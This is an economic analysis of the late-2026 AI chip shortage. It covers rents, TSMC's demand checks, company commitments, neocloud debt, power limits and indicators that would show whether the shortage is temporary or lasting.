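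Falling token prices and rising chip rents both reduce AI companies' margins. Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose 48%. A company that rented B200s at market prices and sold tokens at those lower prices would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each hour of rental to keep the same margin (1.48 divided by 0.51). Better software may have provided some of that increase. Anthropic also rents many of its chips under older or longer contracts, so its costs probably rose less.

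Even so, Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Those rates imply that Anthropic added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

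At 47% growth a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would still multiply 4.7 times in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of new chips is growing 2.5 times a year. That growth in revenue could slow a good deal more and still outpace the supply of computing. But the shortage could end even while revenue is rising, if it rises more slowly than AI companies assumed when they ordered their chips.

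### How TSMC discounts what customers ask for

TSMC has to plan before it knows which demand forecasts will come true. Wei told investors in July that TSMC assesses demand from the bottom up and the top down. The bottom-up estimate presumably starts from what chip designers request, and the top-down one from how much computing the world can install. Wei said that "all the truth together is not a truth", meaning that he expects the designers' total to be too high because chief executives have to be aggressive.

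TSMC therefore talks to its customers' customers, mainly the large cloud companies, and checks the progress of their data centres. It looks at each building, its location, the demand for it and the racks. Wei said the aim was to make sure TSMC's chips don't end up in storage. On TSMC's January 2026 call, he also said he had talked to the cloud companies himself and double-checked their finances.

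By October, 박 reports, TSMC was considering the cloud companies' capital spending and finances, the construction of their data centres and the supply of power. The company said that its estimate of demand still exceeded supply after allowing for these limits.

An example with invented numbers shows what that claim means. Suppose TSMC can make enough wafers for 90 accelerators, and estimates demand in stages:

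| Estimate of demand | Accelerators | Compared with supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything that chip designers request | 150 | 67% above |
| What cloud companies plan to install | 125 | 39% above |
| What their buildings can power | 115 | 28% above |
| What they can also pay for | 110 | 22% above |

TSMC excludes two-thirds of the apparent shortage and still finds that it can't make enough. Its October statement is stronger evidence than a long order book, because these checks would eliminate a backlog made up only of duplicate orders. But TSMC hasn't published its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how much it discounts. 郑 reports that customers were still raising their requests in October, so last quarter's discount may be too small for this quarter's orders.

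The checks work best for the near future. An inspector can see whether a data centre that opens next spring has a roof and a power line, but a fab that TSMC starts now will mainly serve data centres that nobody has begun to build. Finances are also hard to predict that far ahead, since a cloud company with plenty of cash in 2026 might be short of it in 2029.

A site visit also can't establish that the tenants will earn enough to stay. In July, an analyst asked Wei about chip designers that invest in the companies that use their chips, and Wei said TSMC doesn't do this. TSMC therefore doesn't use its own money to inflate demand, but some of the chip designers it supplies may.

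### Who is paying for the chips

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, based on the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). In 2025 they spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

These four and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

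Much of the $3 trillion is a poor guide to chipmakers' future sales. A company that signs a 20-year lease on a data centre has to pay for the building, but it can often decide later how many accelerators to install and how often to replace them. If money ran short, it might cut its next chip order because it would still owe the rent.

Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow has turned negative, meaning that their capital spending now exceeds the cash from running their businesses. They therefore depend partly on savings and investors to fund that spending. This doesn't mean they are about to stop buying chips, because both remain very profitable and can borrow easily, but they can't keep raising their spending by 80% a year unless revenue from AI rises too.

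Anthropic depends far more on growth. Its filing to go public disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would come to about $90 billion a year, which is more than its current annual revenue.

If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it will pass $90 billion a year well before the middle of 2027, and the company's $895 billion of commitments will look affordable. If revenue levels off, Anthropic will need outside money or easier terms from its suppliers. It sold about $81 billion of shares when it listed on the stock market in November, less than a tenth of the commitments. Counting the commitments as certain demand therefore means assuming that Anthropic will keep growing.

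### What neoclouds earn and what they owe

Neoclouds have less room for error because many borrow to buy accelerators. In October Jensen Huang said a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and can earn $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the $40 billion with contracts that data-centre companies have disclosed.

| How long the customer commits | Example | Yearly revenue per megawatt, $ million |
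| --- | --- | --- |
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About 40 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC estimate) | 22–50 |
| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | Over 20 |
| Five years | Nvidia renting from IREN | 18.2–18.7 |
| Five years | Nscale's average | 13.45 |
| Five years | Microsoft renting from IREN | 9.7 |

Current rents are consistent with the top row. A B200 rented all year at $9.52 an hour earns about $83,000. Each one uses two kilowatts, so a megawatt can power 500 of them, which together earn about $42 million a year.

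Huang's revenue figure is therefore realistic, but only for customers who can leave within months. A neocloud that wants revenue guaranteed for five years has to accept less than half as much a year. This suggests that the companies signing the contracts don't expect today's rents to last. Suppose a data centre could earn $40 million per megawatt in its first year, but its owner signs a five-year contract for $18.5 million per megawatt a year. That brings in the same total as charging $40 million in the first year and about $13 million, two-thirds less, in each of the next four.

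That isn't clear evidence of a coming glut, because a chip earns less as it ages even if newer chips stay scarce, and owners accept a discount in return for certainty. Microsoft and IREN also signed their deal in November 2025, before rents rose in 2026. Still, an owner who was sure that the shortage would last until 2030 would have little reason to sign at $18.5 million.

Long and short contracts carry different risks. If a neocloud borrows the full $50 million and repays it in equal instalments over five years, it owes $12.5 million a year at an illustrative interest rate of 8%, or $13.9 million at 12%. On short contracts, it could easily pay either amount in 2026. Ignoring running costs, rents would have to fall by about two-thirds before it missed a payment at 12%. H100 rents fell by at least that much between the 2023 rush and August 2024.

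At $13.45 million a year, the same increase in interest turns a small surplus into a loss. A deal at $9.7 million can't repay the loan within five years at either rate, so it works only if construction costs less, the customer pays in advance or the site keeps earning after that. Long contracts protect a neocloud from falling rents but not from rising interest rates on debt it has yet to take on or refinance.

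By late 2026 borrowing was getting more expensive, and Phillips expected this to raise the cost of providing AI. Neocloud shares were also falling. CoreWeave and Nebius each lost 11% on the day SemiAnalysis reported signs of a broader fall in rental prices. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a neocloud to raise money by selling shares, one of its main alternatives to debt.

### How a credit squeeze would turn a shortage into a surplus

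In an invented example, buyers want 120 new accelerators and the industry can make 100. Companies that pay from their own cash want 70 of the 120, and companies that depend on borrowing want the other 50.

Lenders become nervous and demand larger deposits or higher interest, so the companies that rely on debt cut their orders from 50 accelerators to 30. Buyers now want 100 in total and can get them all, so the shortage ends, even though nobody finds AI less useful.

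Delivery times then shorten. Companies with plenty of cash had ordered early because they feared a long wait, and they now cancel 10 orders that they don't need yet. Some neoclouds can't refinance their loans, and their lenders sell 10 used accelerators to customers who would otherwise have bought new ones. Finally, suppliers open the factories they began building during the shortage.

| Stage | New accelerators wanted | New accelerators the industry can make |
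| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the squeeze | 120 | 100 |
| Lenders tighten | 100 | 100 |
| Buyers cancel early orders | 90 | 100 |
| Lenders resell used chips | 80 | 100 |
| New factories open | 80 | 130 |

Orders have fallen by a third and nearly two-fifths of the industry's capacity is idle, but total AI use may have grown over the same period. When a neocloud goes bankrupt, its accelerators still work, and a new owner who bought them cheaply can rent them out for less.

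The squeeze can also reinforce itself. Falling rents reduce the value of the accelerators that secure neoclouds' loans, which makes lenders more cautious and forces more sales.

Nvidia's November forecast implied that demand was about 14% above what it could supply, so a 12% cut in customers' orders would be enough to close the gap.

Richer companies could stop the process by buying what the neoclouds give up. In November, when some Chinese companies reduced their DRAM orders, North American cloud companies bought the supply instead. Nvidia also has a reason to help. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that Huang steers chips toward neoclouds because Nvidia would be weaker if a few hyperscalers controlled all AI computing, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. But if Nvidia lends customers money to buy its chips, it takes on their risk, and its sales become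 a less reliable measure of real demand.

A squeeze therefore seems more dangerous if it also reaches the hyperscalers. They could absorb a failure among neoclouds in 2026, but would find it harder in a year when their own investors were demanding lower spending.

### Why a power shortage can leave chips unused

A company that runs out of electricity has to stop installing chips, even if it has money and customers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power.

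New AI chips will need a very large amount of electricity. JPMorgan expects companies to ship 23.3 million of them in 2027. If each needs 1.5 kilowatts on average, including cooling, together they will need about 35 gigawatts. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had an estimated capacity of 0.95 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). The industry would have to switch on the equivalent of about 37 such sites in about a year.

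Grid connections are slow. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had asked for its connection nearly five years earlier. Large data centres can also wait years for a utility to build lines and substations. Some developers avoid part of the wait by generating power on site, but then they need turbines and fuel.

Data centres can be late even where power is available. In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was behind schedule on a data centre. CoreWeave's customer agreed to start later and kept the full value of its contract, so the delay postponed revenue but did not reduce demand.

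Local opposition is making sites harder to find. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

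These votes cover a tiny share of American towns, and a developer who loses in one can try another. But moving takes time, because the developer has to find land and apply for power again. The votes will probably delay data centres planned for 2028 and later more than those already under construction. Similar limits would disrupt construction much more if whole states adopted them.

A power shortage can cause large swings in chip orders. Suppose companies buy 30 gigawatts of accelerators in one year but can power only 24, so they store the other six. The next year they can again power 24 gigawatts, so they install the six from storage and buy only 18. Orders fall by 40%, although the companies switch on the same amount of computing in both years. If chipmakers had meanwhile expanded to make 36 gigawatts a year, half of their capacity would be idle.

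This would look like a glut to chipmakers, even though computing would remain scarce for AI users the whole time. TSMC visits data centres to try to prevent such a glut, and its October conclusion that demand still exceeded supply suggests that power wasn't yet the main limit at the sites it checked. Smaller companies' sites could be worse off.

Whether owners still run old chips is another clue. An owner with too little electricity would normally switch off A100s and use the power for Blackwells, which do far more work per kilowatt. Owners who keep their A100s running may have spare power, be unable to get enough new chips, or have customers who don't want to move off them.

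### Better software

Better software can add computing capacity without any new chips or electricity. By JPMorgan's figures, companies shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and will ship 16.3 million in 2026. If software improvements got 30% more work from all of them, the gain would equal 7.9 million extra chips, almost half of 2026's shipments.

Recent gains have been much larger than 30%. 龙 reports Dylan Patel's estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 60-fold a year. Patel says most of the improvement over the past three years came from the models themselves, with further gains from designing models and chips to suit each other.

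People moved to better AI models and gave them longer tasks, so they needed far more accelerators than if they had kept using AI of the same quality for the same tasks. Patel expects the shortage to continue indefinitely because each new model can do more useful work, and the amount of such work grows faster than the supply of computing.

He may be right about the past few years, but his argument depends on customers always preferring the better model. Ramp's data suggest that experienced business users now often choose a cheaper one. Token use can then surge while demand for chips weakens. If people use three times as many tokens but each token needs a quarter as much computing, accelerators' total work falls by 25%.

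### Training pauses and the October fall in chip shares

Pauses in training could also reduce demand for accelerators, and several occurred in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), after pausing some training for two weeks in August. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

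Pauses this short barely affect the need for chips. If a company uses a third of its accelerators for its largest training runs and leaves that third idle for six weeks, it loses less than 4% of its computing for the year. In practice, it can use most of those chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

Anthropic's other decision, to pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, could matter more. Customers have paid more for AI largely because new models could do things that old ones couldn't. If a company trains better models but can't sell them for a year or two, it must pay for the chips without the extra revenue, and commitments like Anthropic's become much harder to meet. A delay of a few months would probably only postpone that revenue.

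In October, investors were already worried about slower AI development. On the day of TSMC's call, shares in Samsung, SK Hynix and the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Kioxia fell sharply. 박 attributes the wider sell-off to calls for slower AI development, doubts about whether AI investments would pay off, and fear that rising interest rates would make those investments harder to finance. 张 reports that TSMC's shares fell almost 3% in overnight American trading, then recovered most of the loss as details of its results came out.

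Higher interest rates reduce the value of future profits even if a company sells as many chips as before, so the fall in share prices isn't evidence that anyone was using less AI. Share prices affect the chip shortage mainly when chip buyers need to raise money, so the later fall in neocloud shares is more worrying than the fall in Samsung's.

### Telling a fall in use from a delay

A chipmaker sees fewer orders whether its customers need less computing or are waiting for a building. Other evidence can separate the two:

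| Evidence | If total use is falling | If buyers are only delayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rents | Fall for old and new chips and for large clusters | Stay high, because working accelerators are scarce |
| Contracts | Customers cancel and lose their deposits | Customers move the dates and keep the full amount |
| Unused accelerators | Idle in buildings that have power | In storage, waiting for buildings |
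| Old chips | Owners switch them off without replacing them | Owners run them for longer |
| Spending by AI users | Falls | Keeps growing as capacity allows |

A credit squeeze would lower orders and rental prices, just as a fall in demand for AI would, but the accelerators would stay busy because new owners would rent them out cheaply. The best test of demand would therefore be how many hours accelerators spend working, which few companies publish.

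Chip rents in late November don't yet fit a general fall in use. B200, H100 and H200 rents rose in the week to November 28, and only B300 rents fell. Unsold servers and lower rents for small clusters are harder to explain as a delay caused by a shortage of buildings, which would normally raise rents for chips already installed. They would make sense if some buyers had ordered more than they needed, or if smaller customers could no longer afford autumn prices.

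## Forecasts that would tell the two views apart

Both sides expect AI chips to stay scarce through 2027. Their forecasts diverge in 2028, mostly because they disagree about how much faster supply will grow than demand.

### How long a gap takes to close

Suppose that at current prices, buyers want *R* times as much new computing power as the industry can supply. Each year supply multiplies by *s* and demand by *d*. If today's supply is 1, supply after *t* years is s^t and demand is R × d^t. The two are equal when:

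t = ln R / (ln s − ln d)

The formula gives an answer only if *s* is larger than *d*. Otherwise the gap stays the same or widens.

In this example, the gap is 30% (*R* = 1.3) and supply grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the computing power of new AI chips. The values of *R* and *d* are illustrative, because nobody can observe either directly.

| Yearly growth in demand | Years until the gap closes |
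| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.2 |
| 2.2 times | 2.1 |
| 2.4 times | 6.4 |
| 2.5 times or more | Never |

Raising *d* by only 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4, triples the wait because the wait depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is small compared with either of them. At 2.4, supply gains only about 4% on demand each year, so it takes more than six years to make up 30%.

No forecaster can measure growth precisely enough to tell whether chip supply will catch up with demand. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, supply that doubles every eight months, instead of Epoch's nine, would grow 2.8-fold a year and close the gap in 1.6 years. Supply that doubles every ten months would grow 2.3-fold a year and never close it.

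The size of today's gap matters less. If it is 14%, as Nvidia's November forecast implied, instead of 30%, every wait in the table halves, but the gap still won't close if demand grows as fast as supply.

Demand growth is especially hard to measure during a shortage, because sales can grow only as fast as supply. Analysts can instead estimate the gap between demand and supply twice, a year apart. If demand was 30% above supply one year and 20% above it the next, supply rose about 8% relative to demand. At that pace, the gap would close in another 2.3 years.

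In August 2026, Nvidia forecast demand 18% above supply. If it publishes similar forecasts in August 2027, a larger gap would favour the lasting view and a smaller one the temporary view. Customers probably inflate their forecasts, but the comparison still works if they inflate them by about the same amount each year.

Higher prices close the gap sooner because some buyers drop out. If the price multiplies by *p*, orders fall to p^(−η) of what they were, where η measures how strongly buyers respond. A single price rise shortens the wait to:

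t = (ln R − η ln p) / (ln s − ln d)

If η is 0.5, an illustrative value, a 20% price rise cuts the wait from 2.1 years to 1.3 when *d* is 2.2, and from 6.4 years to 4.2 when *d* is 2.4. A 69% rise would end the queue at once. Even if demand grew as fast as supply, raising prices 10% every year would close a 30% gap in about five and a half years. The "never" entries in the table therefore assume that prices stay at today's level.

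### What each view predicts

Jay Goldberg expects a price war in 2028, while Ben Bajarin expects demand to exceed supply by 5 to 10% that year. The thresholds below are this report's, and neither Goldberg nor Bajarin has endorsed them. A result between two thresholds would not show which forecast is right.

| Measure | End of 2027, both views | End of 2028, temporary | End of 2028, lasting | 2030, temporary | 2030, lasting |
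| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly rent of a B200 | Above $6 | Below $4 | Above $5 | Below $2 | Above $3 |
| Delivery time for the newest accelerator | Over 26 weeks | Under 13 weeks | Over 26 weeks | Under 13 weeks | Over 26 weeks |
| Use of N3 and N2 capacity | Above 95% | Below 85% | Above 95% | Below 85% | Above 95% |
| Contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | Above $45 | Below $25 | Above $40 | Below $15 | Above $30 |
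| TSMC's capital spending that year | $70–90 billion | No higher than in 2027 | At least 15% above 2027 | At least 25% below its peak | A new record |
| Orders cancelled during the year | Under 5% | Over 15% | Under 5% | No clear prediction | Under 5% |
| Accelerators idle despite having power | Under 5% | Over 15% | Under 5% | Over 10% | Under 5% |

The two views share a column for 2027 because the glut Goldberg describes depends on factories that open later. Memory is a partial exception. Sigmaintell's forecast, as reported by Chiang, conflicts with Micron's, and at least one of them should look wrong by the end of 2027.

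The rent thresholds refer to the index from Ornn, which tracks what people pay to rent accelerators. On that index, the B200 rented for $8.92 an hour in early December 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Performance per dollar normally improves by about 30% a year. If computing stayed as scarce as it is now, that improvement alone would lower the B200's rent to about $6.90 at the end of 2027, $5.30 at the end of 2028 and $3.10 at the end of 2030. Rents well below those levels would suggest that the shortage had eased.

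The other thresholds come mostly from earlier shortages, such as Dell's waits of 8 to 12 weeks after the H100 squeeze and the drop in factory use after the pandemic shortage. At the $25 threshold for DDR5, a wafer of ordinary DRAM would bring in roughly as much revenue as a wafer of HBM.

If chips are still scarce at the end of 2028, Goldberg will have been wrong about the date but could still be right that the shortage is temporary. The 2030 columns are the proper test of the two views, because the new fabs should be running fully by then.

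TSMC's spending is the least useful measure in the short run. Goldberg and Bajarin both expect it to be high in 2027, so analysts' forecasts of $75 billion to $90 billion for that year don't support either view. Cancelled orders are useful mainly when the market turns. If buyers cancelled a large share of their orders in 2028, few doubtful orders might be left to cancel by 2030.

The author would consider the shortage over if, for two quarters in a row, a buyer with a finished building can get the newest accelerator within 13 weeks and the B200 rents for at least 25% less than ageing alone would explain. Delivery times measure the queue directly. The rent condition is needed because Nvidia could end the queue by charging much more, and computing would still be scarce.

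TSMC doesn't publish how fully it uses each process, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as its gross margin. Idle fabs normally lower the margin, but it can also fall for other reasons. It dropped 1.3 percentage points to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, when demand was very strong, because N2 was still new and expensive to run. According to 张, TSMC also expects its overseas fabs to take 3 to 4 points off the margin over the next several years. A margin of 62% in 2028 would therefore be poor evidence that TSMC had spare capacity.

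Idle accelerators are also hard to count, because a rented chip may be sitting unused. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers renting machines short-term kept them even after prices rose. Some were probably holding machines they didn't need every hour, in case they couldn't rent them again.

### Measures that can mislead

Accelerator shipments will probably rise under either view. They rise during a shortage because suppliers sell everything they can make, and they can keep rising in the first months of a glut while suppliers fill old orders.

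A chip's rent can also fall during a shortage, because the chip loses value when a better one arrives. Suppose a Rubin does three times as much work as a B200 and rents for $15 an hour. A customer who could get either would pay no more than $5 an hour for the B200. The B200's rent could fall by more than 40% while companies were still queuing for Rubins.

A better test is to compare the rent on the newest chip with the cost of owning it. Repaying a loan for a one-gigawatt data centre over five years at 8% interest costs about $12.5 billion a year, or about $2.85 an hour for each of its 500,000 B200s. A rent of $8.92 an hour is about three times that, which leaves plenty to pay for electricity and staff. If new chips rented for little more than the cost of financing and running them, owners would no longer be earning much from scarcity.

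Different rent indexes can give very different results for the same chip. In the three months to early December, the B200's rent rose 40% on Ornn's index, from $6.38 to $8.92, but 20% on SemiAnalysis's, from $5.52 to $6.62. Comparing the earlier figure from one index with the later figure from the other would show a rise of 62% if the earlier figure came from SemiAnalysis, or 4% if it came from Ornn. Some samples are also small. EconoTimes based its October figure for advertised H100 rents on 36 listings.

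The number of tokens that AI companies sell can be a misleading measure of demand for chips. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that average token prices fell 39% that month. Spending rose only 8%, after rising 40% in October.

If the lower price caused all of the extra use, the elasticity of use was about 1.2. That would support the Jevons argument that cheaper AI increases the total demand for computing. But AI use was growing quickly anyway. If it would have risen by 40% without the price cut, the elasticity was only about 0.5. The average price also falls when customers switch to smaller models, which need less computing for each token, so selling 79% more tokens may have required far less than 79% more computing.

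Share prices are an even worse guide. In July 2026 South Korea's main share index fell by a record 33%, led by SK Hynix and Samsung (Armani 2026, *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*). Part of the selling came from investors who had borrowed heavily and had to sell when prices fell. The B200's rent fell 13% between July 20 and August 17, but by early December it was well above its July level, so the July crash did not mark the end of the chip shortage.

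### Whether new supply or failing demand caused an easing

Rents can fall because owners have more accelerators to rent out or because customers want fewer of them. The total hours that accelerators are in use would usually show which. Suppose rents fall by 30% in a year. If the number of installed accelerators grows by 60% and total hours in use rise by 55%, new supply is the main cause. If the number installed grows by only 20% and hours in use fall by 5%, demand has fallen.

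If those hours are unknown, the date when the shortage eases is another clue. New factories will add little before 2028, so if the queue disappeared in 2027, the most likely explanation would be weaker demand than TSMC expected. From mid-2028, enough factories should be running that either weak demand or new supply could plausibly explain it.

Another useful sign is how many inputs ease at once. New factories open at different times, so new supply would probably relieve one input while others stayed short. For example, DRAM prices might fall while customers still waited for N3 wafers. If AI companies cut their spending instead, memory, wafers, packaging and rents would all ease within a few quarters.

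Forward prices can indicate when rents will fall but not why. Silicon Data, which publishes rental indexes, calculates future rents from contracts of different lengths. Suppose a one-year contract costs $9 an hour and a two-year contract costs $7.50. Under the two-year contract, one hour in each year costs $15 in total, so the implied rent for the second year is $15 minus $9, or $6. Future rents below today's are consistent with new supply, weaker demand or both, according to a member post at CFA UK, an association of investment professionals.

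The causes of an easing in the shortage are hard to separate. In November 2026, for example, short-term rents dipped when the American licensing rule on chips that serve Chinese companies took effect. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the fall was a one-time event, and Silicon Data's head of research had seen no effect on demand.

The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that the rule might return about one gigawatt of computing to the market. That is roughly 4% of the capacity of all AI chips shipping in 2026. The freed capacity would not support either view of the shortage, because it would come from the rule rather than from new factories or falling demand for AI.

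The rule could still reduce the shortage substantially if it cuts Nvidia's sales. Researchers at an investment bank predicted that it could reduce them by up to $66 billion in 2027. Nvidia's growth forecast implies revenue of roughly $725 billion in its next fiscal year. If customers' forecasts still included the lost sales, removing them would shrink the gap between demand and supply from 14% to about 5%, even if people found AI just as useful as before.

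Other signs look more like weak demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had committed to rent. Small companies did the same in 2024, while the largest buyers were still short of chips. The evidence against a lasting shortage would be much stronger if large AI companies also began to sublet their servers.

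### Prediction markets on chip prices

The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket already let people bet on the cost of renting accelerators. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 65 cents corresponds roughly to a 65% probability. Armani gives Polymarket's odds for the end of 2026 as of August 17, so they are not current.

| Outcome at the end of 2026 | Rent on August 17 | Probability on August 17 |
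| --- | --- | --- |
| B200 rents for less than $6 an hour | $6.17 | 65% |
| B200 rents for less than $3.50 an hour | $6.17 | 5% |
| H200 rents for less than $5 an hour | $4.99 | 60% |

Bettors expected rents to fall slightly and thought a collapse was very unlikely. They were right to doubt a collapse, but by early December the B200's rent had risen to $8.92. It would have to fall by a third to end the month below $6. One wrong forecast made with 65% confidence doesn't discredit a market, since about a third of such forecasts should be wrong.

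A better reason for caution is that very little money is at stake. *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Allium. By late July, bettors had traded $4.4 million of Kalshi's contracts on accelerator rents and $285,000 of Polymarket's, while more than $70 billion of oil futures are traded each day. Two days before a Kalshi contract closed, its price typically implied a rent about 10% away from the final one, which is a large error for such a short forecast.

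Markets on other parts of the shortage are smaller still. By mid-August, bettors had traded $230 million of contracts on company valuations but only $124,000 on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and margin and Broadcom's AI revenue. Kalshi's contracts on memory prices, which opened on August 1, had traded $13,000. Kalshi also lists bets on the capital spending of chip buyers such as Google and Meta, but that spending can rise simply because chips cost more.

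The short period these markets cover is a bigger problem than their size. Kalshi uses its contracts to estimate chip rents up to a year ahead, and in the summer of 2026 it expected rents to stay fairly constant. A chip's rent normally falls by about a fifth or more as it ages, so a flat forecast implied that computing would remain scarce until mid-2027. Goldberg and Bajarin would both agree with that, so separating their views requires prices for 2028 and beyond.

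Futures on a traditional exchange might eventually provide those prices. CME Group planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rents on October 5, each covering a month's rent for one chip. Neoclouds could use them to protect themselves against falling rents, and AI companies against rising ones. Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME did not get approval from the American futures regulator in time. Even after a launch, contracts for distant years might attract few traders, because nobody knows how quickly newer chips will make a B200 obsolete.

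Forecasting sites could ask more useful questions now. These are the author's suggestions:

- Will Ornn's B200 index average less than $4 in December 2028?
- Will TSMC's capital spending be lower in 2028 than in 2027?
- Will the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip be below $25 at the end of 2028?
- Will Nvidia tell investors in August 2030 that supply is limiting its revenue?

Adding a conditional question about why the shortage ended would help. If B200 rents average less than $4 in December 2028, will the computing power of AI chips sold that year be at least twice the 2027 figure? A high probability would mean forecasters expect new supply to end the shortage, while a low one would mean they expect weak demand to end it.

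### How forecasts from 2023 to 2025 turned out

Several people predicted during the first rush for accelerators that the shortage would soon ease. Most of them were too early.

| Forecast | When | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging is unlikely to stay a serious bottleneck after 2024 | August 2023 | Still tight in July 2026 |
| TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, expects the packaging shortage to ease within about a year and a half | September 2023 | Huang still called packaging a bottleneck in early 2025 |
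| SemiAnalysis expects the H100 rental market to cool | December 2023 | Rents fell sharply in 2024 |
| UBS sees shorter waits as a possible sign that Nvidia's near-term growth is peaking | Early 2024 | Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept growing, and tripled in the 21 months to October 2026 |

The correct forecast, from SemiAnalysis, was only about H100 rental prices, not about whether the whole industry would have enough accelerators. Anyone who relied on it and treated the relief as permanent would still have been wrong.

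Some warnings are too vague to be judged right or wrong. In 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in *AI's $600B Question* that the belief that everyone needed to stockpile GPUs was a "delusion". The fall in H100 rental prices seemed to support him, but their later recovery did not. Cahn set no date for an end to the shortage, and a stockpile could have looked foolish or sensible depending on when its owner needed the chips.

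Even people who expected strong demand often underestimated it. Chip sales are now likely to pass $1 trillion in 2026, well ahead of Bajarin's 2025 forecast, although much of the increase comes from higher prices caused by the shortage.

A forecaster could have been right about supply and still badly wrong about when the shortage would end. With demand 30% above supply and supply growing 2.5-fold a year, someone who expected demand to grow 1.8-fold a year would have used the gap-closing formula to predict an end to the shortage in about ten months. If demand actually grew 2.5-fold a year, the gap would still have been 30% ten months later.

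This record of missed forecasts is a reason to doubt predictions that the shortage will end soon, but it is weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. The forecasts all failed during the same surge in demand, so they are closer to one large error than to several independent ones. Any such list is also unrepresentative, because people remember the forecasts that failed badly. And while companies expected modest growth in 2023, Nvidia and its suppliers are now committing hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand will keep growing fast, so the next big forecasting error could be to overestimate demand.
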